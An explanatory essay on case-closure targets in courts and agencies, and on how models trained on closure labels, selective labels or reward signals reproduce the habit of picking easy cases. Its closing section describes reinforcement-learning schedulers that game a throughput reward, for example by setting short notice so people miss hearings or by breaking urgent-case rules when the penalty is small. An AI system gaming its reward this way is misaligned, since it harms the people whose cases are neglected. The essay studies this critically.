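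Part of the time saved on a motion was lost to delay later in the same case. Petkun also found that appeal courts more often reversed rulings made under the shorter deadline. In the appendix, the share of rulings upheld on appeal was usually 3 to 4 percentage points higher when the judge had the longer deadline. The difference disappears in the narrowest comparison, limited to motions from the seven days on either side of the cut-off, but that comparison uses less data and is less precise. Judges granted and denied motions at about the same rates under both deadlines. Petkun's 2020 thesis found only mixed evidence of any effect on quality, so the finding on reversals is less secure than the finding on speed, which has hardly changed between versions.

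### What appeals can show about errors

Both the Croatian and the American studies use appeals to judge quality, because nobody records which decisions are wrong. A losing party appeals only if they think the decision is wrong, have enough at stake and can afford to continue. The decision is reversed only if the appeal court agrees with them. Each of these conditions can change even if judges make mistakes just as often as before.

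Suppose a court makes 1,000 decisions, 100 of them wrong, and an appeal court that never errs reverses every wrong decision that reaches it.

| Invented court with 100 wrong decisions | Appeals against wrong decisions | Appeals against sound decisions | Appeal rate | Share of appeals that succeed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary year | 30 | 20 | 5% | 60% |
| Judges explain decisions badly | 30 | 40 | 7% | 43% |
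| Judges explain decisions well | 30 | 10 | 4% | 75% |
| Half of the losers can't afford to appeal | 15 | 10 | 2.5% | 60% |

The number of wrong decisions is the same in every row. When judges explain their decisions better, fewer people appeal against sound ones, so the appeal rate falls and the share of successful appeals rises. Anyone who used that share as a measure of quality would think the court had got worse.

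The Croatian result is an appeal rate, so shorter or less careful explanations could produce it even if the outcomes were right. Poor explanations are also harmful, because they lead people into appeals they will lose. Petkun's result is better evidence of error. Parties appealed at about the same rate under both deadlines, which makes it less likely that a change in who appealed explains the difference in reversals. The 40% figure from the 2018 draft is weaker because it compares cases by when judges closed them. An appeal court may also send a case back for reasons other than a mistake by the judge, such as a later change in the law.

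*Manna from Heaven for Judges* (Engel and Weinshall, 2020) cites research in which time pressure made appeal judges more inclined to uphold the original decision. A throughput target for an appeal court could therefore lower the reversal rate of the courts below it without improving their decisions. Engel and Weinshall also suggest that a judge who wants to avoid appeals, and therefore reversals, might give each side part of what it asked for, because a party that loses completely is more likely to appeal. Croatia includes reversals in its appraisal of judges to discourage them from trading quality for volume, but this also gives judges a reason to avoid outcomes that invite an appeal, whether or not those outcomes are correct.

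Appeals also reveal least about the quality of decisions where people have little money at stake or little help. In Israeli small claims courts, where most parties are private individuals without lawyers, only about 1.2% of cases are appealed. Only two of the cases in Engel and Weinshall's sample had led to an appeal, so they had to look for other signs of quality.

### Israeli judges with fewer cases

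In 2012 Israel tried out evening court hearings in two of its six court districts and appointed six senior registrars, who have the powers of a judge in small cases, to hold them. Officials chose the districts because their courthouses were conveniently located, with food, parking and security guards nearby. As a side effect, new civil cases per judge fell by about 14% in those districts, while the number elsewhere stayed about the same. Engel and Weinshall compared random samples of small claims resolved in 2011 and 2014. They left out the new registrars' cases, so the comparison covers what the other judges did with the time they gained.

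| Small claims | Lighter caseload: 2011 | Lighter caseload: 2014 | Other districts: 2011 | Other districts: 2014 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Judge decided the merits | 20% | 42% | 21% | 21% |
| Parties settled | 38% | 30% | 48% | 49% |
| Judge heard a witness | 55% | 67% | 58% | 56% |
| Judge wrote the ruling in chambers instead of giving it orally | 46% | 66% | 52% | 54% |
| Average pages in the ruling | 1.42 | 2.48 | 1.62 | 1.50 |
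| Plaintiff won in full | 9% | 26% | 11% | 10% |
| Average share of the claim recovered | 32% | 47% | 34% | 36% |

The judges put the time into their cases, but the cases took about as long to resolve as before. A manager who looked only at speed would have concluded that the extra staff had achieved nothing. Earlier research on Israeli courts found that judges close more cases when they have more to close, and suggested that appointing more judges therefore doesn't raise output. Engel and Weinshall's results offer a different explanation for that pattern, which is that judges with fewer cases do more work on each.

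The Israeli study is evidence about pressure in general, since no target changed there, but it helps show what judges cut when they are short of time. Judges with heavier caseloads heard fewer witnesses, relied more on settlements and gave plaintiffs less of what they claimed. Engel and Weinshall offer several possible reasons why plaintiffs got less, including that plaintiffs have to prove their claims, which takes time, and that a tired judge may find it easier to leave things as they are. The draft study of the six-month list also found that rulings near a deadline favoured defendants. Both results fit poorly with the Croatian claim that rushed rulings cost defendant firms a third of their profits.

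A 14% lighter caseload gives a judge only about 16% more time per case, yet the share of cases that judges decided on the merits doubled and the share of complete wins for plaintiffs nearly tripled. Engel and Weinshall suggest that the extra staff may have arrived when judges badly wanted to do better work, and that further caseload reductions might achieve less. Only two districts were affected, so some other local change could also have contributed. The effect on witnesses disappears when Engel and Weinshall control for case characteristics, and the effect on settlements depends on how they calculate the uncertainty. The increases in merits decisions, written rulings and complete wins hold in all their checks, though it remains unknown whether plaintiffs deserved to win more often.

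Another way to measure quality is to count how often other judges cite an opinion. Ash and MacLeod (2015), in *Intrinsic Motivation in Public Service*, found that when judges on US state supreme courts had less time pressure, they wrote better-researched opinions, which other judges cited more often. The pressure fell, for example, when a state created a new appeal court below the supreme court. Citations measure whether an opinion is useful to other judges, even if nobody can appeal against it. They are little help in assessing decisions on small claims or benefit appeals, which other judges will probably never cite.

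### What the extra speed is worth

A rise in reversals doesn't prove that a target does more harm than good. Suppose parties appeal one ruling in ten, and the shorter deadline of the six-month list raises the share of appealed rulings that are reversed by 3.5 percentage points. Among 1,000 rulings, that means three or four extra reversals. The shorter deadline would also cut waiting by 0.8 months per motion, or about 24,000 days in total, which is almost 19 years for each extra reversal. Later delays in the same cases would reduce that saving, and mistakes that nobody appealed would add to the harm.

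Whether faster decisions are worth some loss of quality depends on how much delay harms the parties. Twenty-four days may matter very little to two companies disputing an old invoice, but may matter more than a small increase in the risk of error to someone who can't work until a court rules on a dismissal. The 2018 draft on the six-month list concluded that the list did more harm than good and that Congress should abolish it. Petkun's later estimates make that conclusion less certain, because they show a modest gain in speed and a modest loss of quality, and there is no agreed way to value either.

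Larger gains in speed are possible. According to Chen and Nagarathinam, Malaysia cut its court backlog by about half in two years under disposal quotas for whole courts. That greatly benefited people who would otherwise have waited years, provided their cases were decided soundly and not merely closed.

Courts can also become faster without a quota. In *Information Frictions and Court Performance*, Carrillo, Chen and colleagues (2026) ran a randomised trial in Chilean family courts, where managers had data on their cases but rarely used them well. Some courts received email reminders, some a simplified dashboard, and some a dashboard that compared them with other courts. Courts with the simplified dashboard resolved cases faster, and their clearance rates rose by about one standard deviation, with no loss of quality. If clearance rates follow a bell curve, that rise would take an average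 court past about five in six of the others. The other two methods produced smaller gains.

The Chilean trial assigned courts at random, so it is better evidence of cause and effect than the comparisons around deadlines. It also supports the point in Holmstrom and Milgrom's model that work can speed up without becoming less careful. A manager who notices a file has sat untouched for two months can get it moving without asking a judge to spend less time on it. But a higher clearance rate can't show whether the harder family cases moved as well as the easy ones.

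## Do people under pressure to close cases choose the easier ones?

Little research measures this choice directly, and the best of it comes from a hospital, not a court. To observe the choice, a researcher has to know which cases were waiting, how hard each one looked at the time, and which one the person took. The studies of Croatian, American and Israeli judges recorded when cases closed and what happened to them afterwards, but not which other files the judge could have opened. Nobody seems to have tracked judges' choices from file to file. There is more evidence about incentives, meaning rules under which people would benefit from choosing easy cases. The most plentiful evidence is testimony from judges who worked under such rules, but most of it comes from unions in dispute with the judges' employer.

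### Emergency doctors and their next patient

The working paper *Task Selection and Workload* (KC, Staats and colleagues, 2017) covers more than 90,000 visits over two years to the emergency department of a large hospital on the US East Coast. A triage nurse assesses each new patient and adds them to an electronic queue, and the doctors on duty pick their next patients from it. KC and colleagues used the time stamps to reconstruct who was waiting at each pick and how many patients the doctor already had.

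They counted a patient as easy if the nurse had rated the case low-acuity, meaning not seriously ill. About 18% of patients were easy by this measure. Doctors had an average of 4.3 patients at a time, and each additional patient raised by 18% the odds that the next pick would be an easy one. If a doctor would otherwise pick an easy patient 18 times in 100, having one more patient raises that to about 21, and having 2.6 more (one standard deviation) raises it to about 25. The estimate allows for the time of day, the season, the number of other doctors on duty and each doctor's usual habits.

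Acuity reflects urgency as well as difficulty, so the easier patients the doctors chose were also less urgent. But a doctor who already has six seriously ill patients may not be able to look after a seventh safely, and a patient with a sprained ankle may then be the right one to take. KC and colleagues note that busy people may have no attention to spare for another complex task. They also suggest that doctors may choose easier patients because finishing a task feels good and gives a sense of progress, and that some may be following the textbook advice to take the shortest job first. The hospital records don't show which of these reasons applied. They also measure the effect of being busy, which may differ from the effect of a quota.

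Doctors varied considerably in how they responded to workload. KC and colleagues estimated a separate response for each doctor and reported a baseline rise of 2.1 percentage points per extra patient, with individual adjustments that had a median of −2.1 points. If the adjustments are added to the baseline, as is usual in such models, the typical doctor hardly responded to workload, and the overall effect came largely from a subset of doctors.

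The working paper estimates that a doctor with an average workload discharged easy patients in a little over half the time that other patients took. A doctor who picks easy patients therefore gets through more patients in the short run. This advantage shrinks as the doctor takes on more patients, but it would disappear only at about 14 patients.

To study longer-run effects, KC and colleagues ranked the doctors by how strongly they favoured easy patients when busy. The half with the stronger preference were slower overall and brought in less revenue. The published version, *Task Selection and Workload* (2020), uses six years of data and reaches a similar result. Once the researchers adjusted for complexity, doctors who favoured easy patients under pressure got through less work, although they had seemed at first to treat more people per shift. Working on easy cases was also associated with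 less improvement in speed over time, perhaps because doctors learn more from difficult patients. Favouring easy patients did benefit the doctors in one way, by keeping their treatment times more even.

These comparisons between doctors are weaker evidence than the finding about their choices. A doctor who is slow with complicated patients has a good reason to avoid them on a busy day, so slowness may cause the preference rather than result from it. The adjustment for complexity is still useful, because without it the same doctors looked more productive.

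The paper also includes a laboratory experiment, which is best left aside. Francesca Gino, one of the paper's four authors, has been accused of falsifying data in other papers, which she denies. Bradley Staats writes on the paper's Many Co-Authors page that Gino ran the laboratory study and had no part in collecting, analysing or reviewing the hospital data.

KC and colleagues also describe the other direct measurement of this kind, research on radiologists by Ibañez and others. Radiologists often departed from the order of their queue to take the shortest task, or one similar to the task they had just finished. They worked more slowly overall when they did so, probably because looking through the queue takes time. Someone who picks short cases can therefore lose even the speed advantage of working shortest-first, since the proof of that advantage assumes that choosing takes no time.

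The nearest counterpart for courts is a study of publication. *Judicial Priorities* examined which kinds of opinion the Illinois appeal courts kept publishing, and which they gave up, when they had to choose, in order to infer what judges value. The same approach could work for the order in which judges take cases, but deciding which opinions to publish is different from deciding whose case to hear.

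### Pay and credit for Spanish and Indian judges

Spain's General Council of the Judiciary has used scales of expected output since 1989, partly to work out how many judges the courts needed. A 2003 law tied judges' pay to these scales. Judges who exceeded 120% of the standard for their post would earn more, and those who fell below 80% through their own fault would lose some of their salary (Doménech Pascual, 2008, *La perniciosa influencia de las retribuciones variables de los jueces*).

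Bagues and Esteve-Volart (2017), in *Performance Pay and Judicial Production*, studied the bonus, which from 2004 was worth 5% to judges who beat their benchmark by 20%. The council had built the benchmarks from credits it set for every task that judges undertake. After the bonus began, more judges passed the threshold and average output rose, but the most productive judges cut their output significantly.

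Bagues and Esteve-Volart consider that cut consistent with a loss of intrinsic motivation. A judge who had worked at 150% of the benchmark out of a sense of duty may have taken the 120% line to mean that 120% was enough. Some fall is normal after an exceptional year, even without a bonus, so the size of the drop matters more than the fact that there was one.

Average output may have risen because judges worked harder or because they chose tasks that earn a lot of credit for little time, and the average alone can't show which. The way the bonus worked suggests a test. Near the end of the counting period, a judge on 115% could gain 5% of salary by earning the few more credits needed to reach 120%, while a judge on 100% was probably too far behind and one on 140% had already qualified. If the bonus led judges to choose easier cases, quick cases with generous credit should be especially common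 among judges just below 120%. They should also be common among judges just below 80%, where the pay cut began.

Doménech Pascual goes further, claiming that the scheme affected how judges ruled as well as how much they did. In this model, paying by output encourages judges to adopt solutions and practices that the law does not support. For example, if a dismissal and a full judgment earned the same credit, the bonus would favour the dismissal even where the claimant was entitled to a judgment. Doménech Pascual concludes that judges should not be paid in this way, and offers some data suggesting that rumours in the courts of such effects were not baseless. The data give modest support to this serious charge, which concerns distorted rulings more than the order in which judges took cases.

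India uses credits without the bonus. Judges have to earn an expected number of units, and each state sets its own norms for how many units a case is worth. Official guidance has called for the High Courts to revise those norms so that judges will take up time-consuming cases instead of putting them off for fear of falling short. The guidance shows that senior figures in the Indian judiciary thought the units might discourage judges from taking hard cases, but not how often judges had put such cases off.

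One obvious fix is to give judges extra units for old cases. As with any case weight, the bonus would have to make up for the additional hours. Even then, judges could earn it with the least work by choosing old cases that had become simple, for instance because the parties had lost interest.

Krishnan and Thomas count about 45.5 million open cases in India's district courts, of which 10% have been open for more than ten years and another 21% for five to ten. Old cases would build up like this if judges avoided hard ones, but also if there were too few judges or many defendants couldn't be found. A case's age isn't enough to tell which of these delayed it.

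### The 700-case quota for US immigration judges

The most detailed testimony comes from US immigration judges, who decide whether people may stay in the country. They work for the Executive Office for Immigration Review (EOIR), part of the Justice Department, so they lack the life tenure of other federal judges. From 1 October 2018, a satisfactory rating required at least 700 completed cases a year, according to the Immigration Policy Tracking Project's *DOJ announces it will evaluate immigration judges*. Judges also had to have fewer than 15% of their appealed cases sent back by the appeal board and meet at least half of six deadlines. Long (2018) reported for the Associated Press that the quota left about two and a half hours for each case. Ashley Tabaddor, the president of the judges' union, called that impossible for complicated asylum claims, which can involve hundreds of pages of documents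 and hours of testimony.

Every judge had the same quota, although they were assigned very different cases. Tabaddor told Government Executive (*Trump Administration Bucks Report to Institute Quotas at Immigration Courts*, 2018) that judges at some large detention centres had easy cases and could complete up to 1,200 a year. Judges in some city courts, where more people had deep ties to the country, struggled to complete 300 or 400.

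Andrew Arthur, a former immigration judge who supports stricter enforcement, gives a similar account of detention courts. In the Center for Immigration Studies' *Trump II Boosts Immigration Judge Hiring to Alleviate the ‘Chokepoint’*, he recalls hearing more than 1,500 cases a year and completing nearly all of them. *The Immigration Court Backlog (Finally) Falls*, also from the Center, attributes this to people in detention having nothing to gain from delay. Judges in other courts, it says, constantly had to choose between meeting their completion goals and granting a postponement that fairness might require.

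But detained cases are not always easy. *Statement of Judge A. Ashley Tabaddor* (Tabaddor, 2020), written testimony to Congress, describes a judge who moved from a complex detained docket to one for families who were not in detention. The new docket allowed several completions in a single session, and the judge completed more cases in three months than in the whole previous year. The judges' union, the National Association of Immigration Judges (2019), stated that a typical detained docket has 100 to 300 cases, while a non-detained one may have 5,000 or more. These figures can mislead because they count open cases rather than completions. A judge with few open cases can still complete many in a year if new ones arrive and close quickly.

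Detained cases may also close quickly because nobody contests them effectively. *Detained Immigration Courts* (Eagly and Shafer, 2024) describes courts whose goals put speed first and where very few people have lawyers. A hearing without a lawyer may take less time because nobody calls witnesses or raises legal objections, though the case may still be hard to decide correctly.

In the quota's first year, completions ranged from 36 to more than 2,000 per judge, according to Tabaddor. Over 60% of judges missed the target of 700, while 19% completed more than 900. Differences between dockets could explain this spread even if no judge picked easy cases, and court managers, not the judges, assigned the dockets. The spread shows why a single number was a poor measure of effort.

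Little of the testimony is about choosing cases. Tabaddor's main complaint was that the quota pushed judges to rush, cut testimony short and refuse postponements. A judge with no control over the docket can still shorten a hard case by hearing less of it. One deadline required judges to finish 95% of cases on the first trial date, and more than 97% of judges missed it. The deadline counted against a judge who allowed extra time because evidence from abroad had arrived late and needed translating.

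Tabaddor added that denying an application is often quicker than granting one, so haste works against the applicant. Disability judges at the Social Security Administration have described the opposite bias. The agency has expected them to issue 500 to 700 decisions or dismissals a year since 2007, and GAO's *Social Security Disability* (2021) found that it had not changed the figure even though case files had grown. *Judges sue Social Security over case 'quotas'* (Ohlemacher, 2013) reported on a lawsuit in which the judges' union alleged that its members sometimes awarded benefits they might otherwise have denied, because that cleared cases faster. Both unions were fighting a quota when they made these claims, and neither claim is a measurement. The claims are consistent, though, because pressure for speed should favour whichever outcome takes less work to justify.

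Immigration court records offer some support for the judges' account. After October 2018, the same judges hearing comparable cases became about 1 percentage point more likely to order the deportation of someone who had missed a hearing, and about 2 points more likely to order deportation after considering the merits. Ordering an absent person deported is among the quickest ways to complete a case. But the administration that set the quota was also openly calling for more deportations, so some judges may have been responding to that message instead of the 700-case quota.

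EOIR's director at the time, James McHenry, rejected the criticism. He said the measures would identify poorly performing courts and reverse a decline in productivity, Government Executive reported. He later told a Senate committee that complaints against judges had fallen for a second year while hearings and completions rose, and took this as proof of the judges' integrity and competence. Complaints are a weak test of either, because someone who speaks little English and has just received a deportation order is unlikely to know how to file one.

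### What replaced the quota

EOIR revoked the individual quota on 19 October 2021. Its acting director, Sirce Owen, left it revoked "at the present time" in a memorandum of 12 September 2025, *Case Priorities and Immigration Court Performance Measures*, and set targets for whole courts instead. Owen asks courts to complete 95% of new detained cases within 60 days and 95% of non-detained ones within a year, with exceptions for cases that have to wait on another authority. The separate limits remove part of the old unfairness between dockets. The requirement to finish 95% of merits hearings on the first date remains, but it now applies to the court as a whole.

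This is close to what the judges' union had asked for. In 2018 the National Association of Immigration Judges' *By the Numbers* accepted court-wide completion goals as a useful management tool and objected only to individual quotas. If one court takes twice as long as another to complete 100 cases, managers can check whether it has fewer judges, fewer law clerks or fewer people with lawyers, and move resources to match. A court-wide target doesn't remove the pressure on individuals, since a local manager can still press a slow judge to work faster. Owen writes that EOIR continually monitors judges' performance anyway.

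Owen also argues that events have refuted the critics, because 735 judges completed 704,514 cases in the 2024 financial year, an average of about 958 each, with no quota in force. This is good evidence against the claim that judges in general could never complete 700, but weaker evidence against the complaint about unequal dockets, because many judges with difficult dockets could have completed far fewer than the average.

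Case completions have since reached a record of nearly 974,000 in the 2026 financial year, and the backlog has fallen by more than 678,000 cases since January 2025 (EOIR, 2026). EOIR also hired over 300 permanent judges that year, so part of the increase in completions reflects added staff.

Changes in scheduling also contributed. Gonzalez and Mayes-Osterman (2026) report in *Breakneck pace in immigration courts is driving up deportation orders* that courts held more than 1,300 mass hearings in June 2026, nearly three times as many as a year earlier, with dozens or hundreds of cases a day assigned to one judge. Many people received little more than a month's notice, down from about six months. Record numbers missed their hearings, and judges ordered them deported. The Justice Department replied that judges were still handling every case fairly and that delay hurts immigrants with valid claims.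 Delay does hurt them, but a faster court doesn't help those who never get to present their claims.

A complicated asylum claim becomes a very short case when the applicant doesn't appear, so a schedule that makes people more likely to miss hearings turns hard cases into easy ones. Nobody in this account had to search the docket for easy cases, so a study that looked only at which files judges picked would miss this effect.

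### Other reasons to take a short case first

A judge may also have good reasons for an order that looks like easy-case selection, such as finishing work that is already under way. Suppose a judge has two trials that each need four hearings, and has time for one hearing a week. If the judge alternates between them, they end in weeks 7 and 8. If the judge finishes one before starting the other, they end in weeks 4 and 8, so one trial ends three weeks sooner without delaying the other.

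Research on Italian courts supports this advice. *Don't Spread Yourself Too Thin* uses the lottery that assigns cases to judges. Judges whom the lottery led to work on many trials at once took longer to complete similar sets of cases. *Multitasking Multi Armed Bandits and the Italian Judiciary* (2016) models two ways to schedule hearings. A judge can give each free slot to the hearing that has waited longest, or schedule each case's hearings together. The second method shortens the average case if each hearing makes the case more likely to end soon, because the judge then prioritizes cases that are nearly done.

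Outside orders can disrupt how judges prioritise their cases. The US judges' union complained that successive administrations had made judges postpone cases near completion to hear new priority cases. Postponing nearly finished cases wastes preparation that a judge may have to repeat, though both the administrations and the judges could describe what they wanted as prioritisation.

Finishing nearly complete cases first and picking easy ones can produce the same rise in closures, and the month-end surge in Croatia probably included some of both. A judge who takes cases in order of arrival and sticks with each one will eventually reach the hard cases that nobody has started, while a judge who picks easy cases may not.

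Some short cases are also urgent. Owen's memorandum asks immigration courts to deal with 95% of requests to reconsider detention within five days. The law allows seven days for reviewing a finding that someone has no credible fear of persecution. A judge who hears these matters before a long asylum trial may be protecting someone's liberty or obeying a statute, even though this order also raises the number of completed cases. To find out whether judges in such a court choose easier cases, a researcher would have to compare short and long cases that were equally urgent and equally ready to be heard.

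## What changes when an algorithm does the sorting?

A caseworker who picks easy files gets a benefit such as a better appraisal, a bonus or a shorter list. Software can favour easy files without any such incentive, because developers fit it to records of which cases closed and when, and the staff who produced those records were often working under a target.

### What a model learns from closing dates

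If the invented office trains its model on the label "closed within 30 days", features associated with quick closure in past cases, such as a late form or a thin file, raise a case's score. Features associated with slow closure, such as medical evidence or the need for an interpreter, lower it. The score only predicts quick closure, even if the office calls it a priority or urgency score.

The time an appeal takes to close includes both the work it needs and the time it spends in the queue. If staff used to leave disability appeals until last, a simple one that took three hours of work may have closed after five months, and it enters the training data as a slow case. The model then reproduces the old order of work because it treats delays caused by that order as a property of the appeals.

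The label also treats all closures alike, whether the case was decided or withdrawn. Suppose that among disability appeals with a representative, 10 in 100 closed within 30 days, all by a decision. Among those without one, 30 in 100 closed in that time, 25 of them because the appellant withdrew. An accurate model will score the first group at 0.10 and the second at 0.30, so unrepresented appellants move up the queue because appellants like them withdraw more often. Quick attention might help some of them, but nobody at the office chose that order. A more accurate model wouldn't fix this, because this one already correctly predicts the outcome the developers chose.

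### Health cost as a stand-in for health need

The best-documented case of a convenient label going wrong comes from US health care, and it involves cost rather than speed. *Dissecting racial bias in an algorithm* (Obermeyer, Powers and colleagues, 2019) examined a commercial algorithm that health systems used to choose patients for extra help, such as dedicated nurses and additional appointments. By industry estimates, tools of this type score about 200 million people in the US each year. At the hospital in the study, the programme automatically selected patients who scored above the 97th percentile, and doctors considered those above the 55th. The hospital wanted to find the patients with the greatest health needs, but the developers had trained the model to predict each patient's medical costs, which insurance claims record in detail.

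The sample contained 6,079 Black and 43,539 White patients. At the automatic cut-off, Black patients averaged 4.8 active chronic conditions, compared with 3.8 for White patients with the same score. The model did not use race, and it predicted costs about equally well for both groups. But care for Black patients cost about $1,800 less a year than care for White patients with the same number of illnesses, so a score based on cost understated how ill Black patients were relative to White patients. Obermeyer and colleagues suggest that barriers to care and distrust of the health system were among the reasons for the lower spending.

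To estimate the size of the effect, the researchers replaced healthier White patients above the cut-off with sicker Black patients below it until the two groups were equally ill at the margin. This raised the Black share of the automatically selected group from 17.7% to 46.5%. No real model could achieve that, because the swaps used each patient's actual number of illnesses, which nobody knows in advance. The researchers also trained three new models that differed only in the label, and compared the 3% of patients each scored highest.

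| Training label | Share of all costs in the top 3% | Share of all active chronic conditions in the top 3% | Black patients in the top 3% |
|---|---|---|---|
| Total cost | 16.5% | 10.5% | 14.1% |
| Avoidable cost (emergencies and hospital stays) | 14.2% | 13.0% | 21.0% |
| Active chronic conditions | 12.1% | 14.8% | 26.7% |

Each label is defensible, and anyone who judged the models by how well they predict cost would choose the first. An actuarial society had used that measure to compare ten widely used algorithms, including this one.

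The manufacturer repeated the analysis on 3.7 million of its own patients and found the same pattern. At equal scores, Black patients had 48,772 more active chronic conditions than White patients. Changing only the model's label, to one that combined health and cost, cut the excess by 84% to 7,758. Part of that improvement was built in, because the new label included health and the test counted illnesses. The test didn't measure how many more sick patients went on to get help.

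The study also changed how others check such models. NIHCM, the foundation that funded the study, reports in *Research Insights* that the researchers offered to help remove bias from other health care algorithms for free. *A bias evaluation checklist for predictive models* now includes a check of whether the prediction target is an appropriate proxy for patients' outcomes or needs. *Detecting, Characterizing, and Mitigating Implicit and Explicit Racial Biases* shows that a sample of 1,024 patients, 3% of the available data, was enough to identify cost as the biased label and pick a better one.

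Closing dates, like medical costs, are an attractive label because they are precise, already in the database and apparently related to what the office wants. But they may well be worse. Sicker patients usually cost more, so the cost model still found many people who needed help. Hard appeals usually take longer to close, so if the people who bring them also lose most by waiting, a model that predicts quick closure will put those people last.

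### Cases with no recorded outcome

A label that measures the right thing can still mislead if the office records it only for the cases it works on. Suppose an agency receives 1,000 complaints of underpayment each quarter, 500 on a standard form and 500 by letter. Staff can investigate only half of the complaints, and the rest lapse. Forms and letters take equally long to investigate, but letters look like more work. In the first quarter, caseworkers with a target for closing cases choose 400 forms and the 100 letters that look easiest to dismiss. Developers then train a model to predict whether an investigation will find an underpayment.

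| | Forms | Letters |
|---|---|---|
| Complaints each quarter | 500 | 500 |
| Real underpayments among them | 200 | 250 |
| First quarter: complaints investigated | 400 | 100 |
| First quarter: underpayments found | 160 | 20 |
| Model's score after the first quarter | 0.40 | 0.20 |
| Second quarter: complaints investigated | 500 | 0 |
| Second quarter: underpayments found | 200 | 0 |

In the second quarter the agency follows the scores and finds 200 underpayments, 20 more than before. The model looks like a success by that count, but it also produces 250 false negatives, which are cases worth investigating that the system set aside. If the agency had investigated only letters, it would have found all 250.

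When the developers retrain the model, they have no second-quarter results for letters. If they keep the older data, letters stay at 0.20. If the database stores "no underpayment found" for complaints that nobody opened, letters drop to 0 out of 500, and the next model will predict no underpayments among them. Those predictions will look perfectly accurate because the database shows none. Police forces that rank crimes by the chance of solving them face the same problem, since a crime that nobody investigates usually stays unsolved.

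Statisticians call this the selective labels problem. *Target Recoverability under Selective Labels* (2026) traces its formal treatment in machine learning to 2017 and notes that medicine has long known a closely related problem, verification bias. Estimates of a test's accuracy can be wrong if doctors confirm the diagnosis only in patients they chose to examine further.

*Performative Prediction with Selective Labels* (Valdrighi, Valera and Raimundo, 2026) proves that retraining only on accepted cases can leave a model as far from the right one as its settings allow. Put in terms of loans, the paper's example has two groups of applicants, 90% and 10% of the total, and everyone would repay. The model has one adjustable number, which raises one group's score as it lowers the other's. With results for everyone, the best setting scores both groups equally. If the lender accepts only the smaller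 group, it sees that everyone in that group repays but gets no results for the larger one. Retraining then pushes the number to its limit and gives the larger group the lowest possible score. A more flexible model could avoid this particular problem, but it would still have no results for 90% of applicants.

Giving extra weight to the kinds of case that staff rarely chose is the obvious repair, but it can't help with kinds they never chose. De-Arteaga, Dubrawski and Chouldechova (2018), in *Learning under selective labels in the presence of expert consistency*, argue that standard corrections often fail even when the data include everything that influenced the staff. They propose filling in some of the missing outcomes with the experts' own judgement where experts consistently agree. That seems risky in an office with a closure target. If every caseworker skips letters to protect their figures,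 their agreement is no evidence of whether the letters had merit.

Some recorded outcomes are also the wrong ones for an algorithm to learn from. For a child-welfare hotline, *When Do LLMs Model the Right Target?* (2026) defines the prediction target as the risk of another report if staff do not investigate. Records of investigated families don't show that risk directly, because the investigation and any services may have changed the outcome. An office with a queue likewise needs to know what would happen to someone who kept waiting, but it can't learn this from cases that staff handled promptly.

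The feedback is more direct with a closing-date label. An appeal that scores 0.08 goes to the bottom of the list, so it doesn't close within 30 days. The developers then use that result to train the next model, which gives similar appeals a lower score.

### One rule in place of many habits

People differ in how often they pick easy cases, and each person's choices vary from one hour to the next. In the emergency department that KC and colleagues studied, a subset of doctors seemed to account for most of the tendency to pick easy patients when busy. In *What's in a Queue?* (2026), an experiment with human workers, people were most likely to pick an easier job just after a new one had arrived. The odds fell by about 16% each time the interval since the last arrival doubled. The workers weren't any faster on the jobs they picked out of turn, and in rounds that tolerated errors, their odds of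 making an error were about 84% higher on those jobs.

Software applies the same preference to every file, and sorts the queue without using up staff time. It can therefore deliver the short average wait that the shortest-first rule promises and that people who search through a queue often fail to achieve. It also prevents some favouritism. A caseworker can move a friend's appeal to the top or put off someone who was rude on the phone, but a formula gives identical files identical scores. (As the hospital algorithm shows, people with identical scores may still have very different needs.)

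The same consistency prevents caseworkers from quietly resisting a bad target. Suppose three in ten caseworkers open hard files regardless of their target, and managers reassign unopened files at random each quarter. A hard file then has a 76% chance of reaching one of those caseworkers within a year (1 − 0.7⁴ = 0.76). If everyone has to follow a single ranking that puts hard files last, and easy ones keep coming, the file has no chance of being opened. Moving it to another office won't help if the agency uses the same software everywhere.

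Differences in caseworkers' habits also produce information. If one caseworker opens letters and another never does, the first one's results show what the second is missing. *Learning with Selectively Labeled Data from Multiple Decision-makers* (2023) studies how to train a model on such records when staff may also have reacted to information missing from the data. An agency that replaces the habits of ten caseworkers with one ranking loses this evidence about the cases at the bottom.

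Having a person make the final decision doesn't necessarily restore the variety. In the hospital study, doctors could decide whether to enrol patients who scored below the automatic cut-off, and 19.2% of the patients who enrolled were Black. Picking patients at random within each band of scores would have given 18.3%, a difference small enough to be chance, so the doctors hardly changed the result even though they had extra information about their patients. Picking those with the most predicted illnesses within each band would have given 26.9%.

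### Schedulers that learn from a reward

A scoring model only turns a file into a number, so any harm depends on the label, the cut-off and what staff do with the scores. A scheduler trained by reinforcement learning tries out different orders of work, usually in a simulation, and receives a reward for each. The training procedure then adjusts it towards the orders that brought higher rewards. If the reward is one point for each case closed in a week, taking the shortest cases first gets the most points, and successful training will end up close to that order without anyone having to label a case as easy.

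A scheduler that controls more than the order of cases has more ways to raise its score. Suppose it also sets hearing dates, and short notice makes people more likely to miss them, as seems to have happened in the US immigration courts. If a missed hearing closes a case in minutes, training would favour short notice, even if nobody in the office had thought of using it to close cases.

Developers can reward an algorithm for more than throughput. *Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning for Intraday Operating Rooms Scheduling under Uncertainty* (2025) trains an operating-room scheduler with a reward that combines the value of completed operations, the cost of overtime and a penalty that grows with the square of a patient's wait. In simulation, the scheduler balanced delays to planned operations against overtime while preserving access for urgent patients.

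Squaring the wait makes a large difference to hard cases. In the office where a hard appeal takes as long as ten easy ones, suppose each closure earns 1 point and a hard appeal loses 0.5 × w² points, where w is the number of weeks it waits. Letting it wait a tenth week raises that loss from 40.5 to 50 points. Closing it before then earns 1 point and avoids 9.5 points of further loss, for a total of 10.5, slightly more than the 10 points for closing ten easy appeals. A week earlier, closing the hard appeal would have been worth only 9.5 points, so the easy appeals would have come first. The 0.5 is a choice about how much delay matters, and a smaller number would leave the hard appeal waiting longer.

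*Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning* also suggests minimum-priority rules, either within the reward or as fixed limits. If a rule protecting urgent cases is only part of the reward, a scheduler that maximises points will break it when the penalty is 50 points and breaking it allows 60 extra closures worth a point each. *The Evidence Ladder for Reinforcement Learning in Healthcare* (2026) warns against expressing hard clinical exclusions only as large penalties for this reason. It adds that rewarding short hospital stays can encourage premature discharge, and that researchers should test how much a scheduler's behaviour changes when they slightly alter the reward. A large change means the developers haven't yet settled what they want the scheduler to do.

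### Language-model agents with a performance indicator

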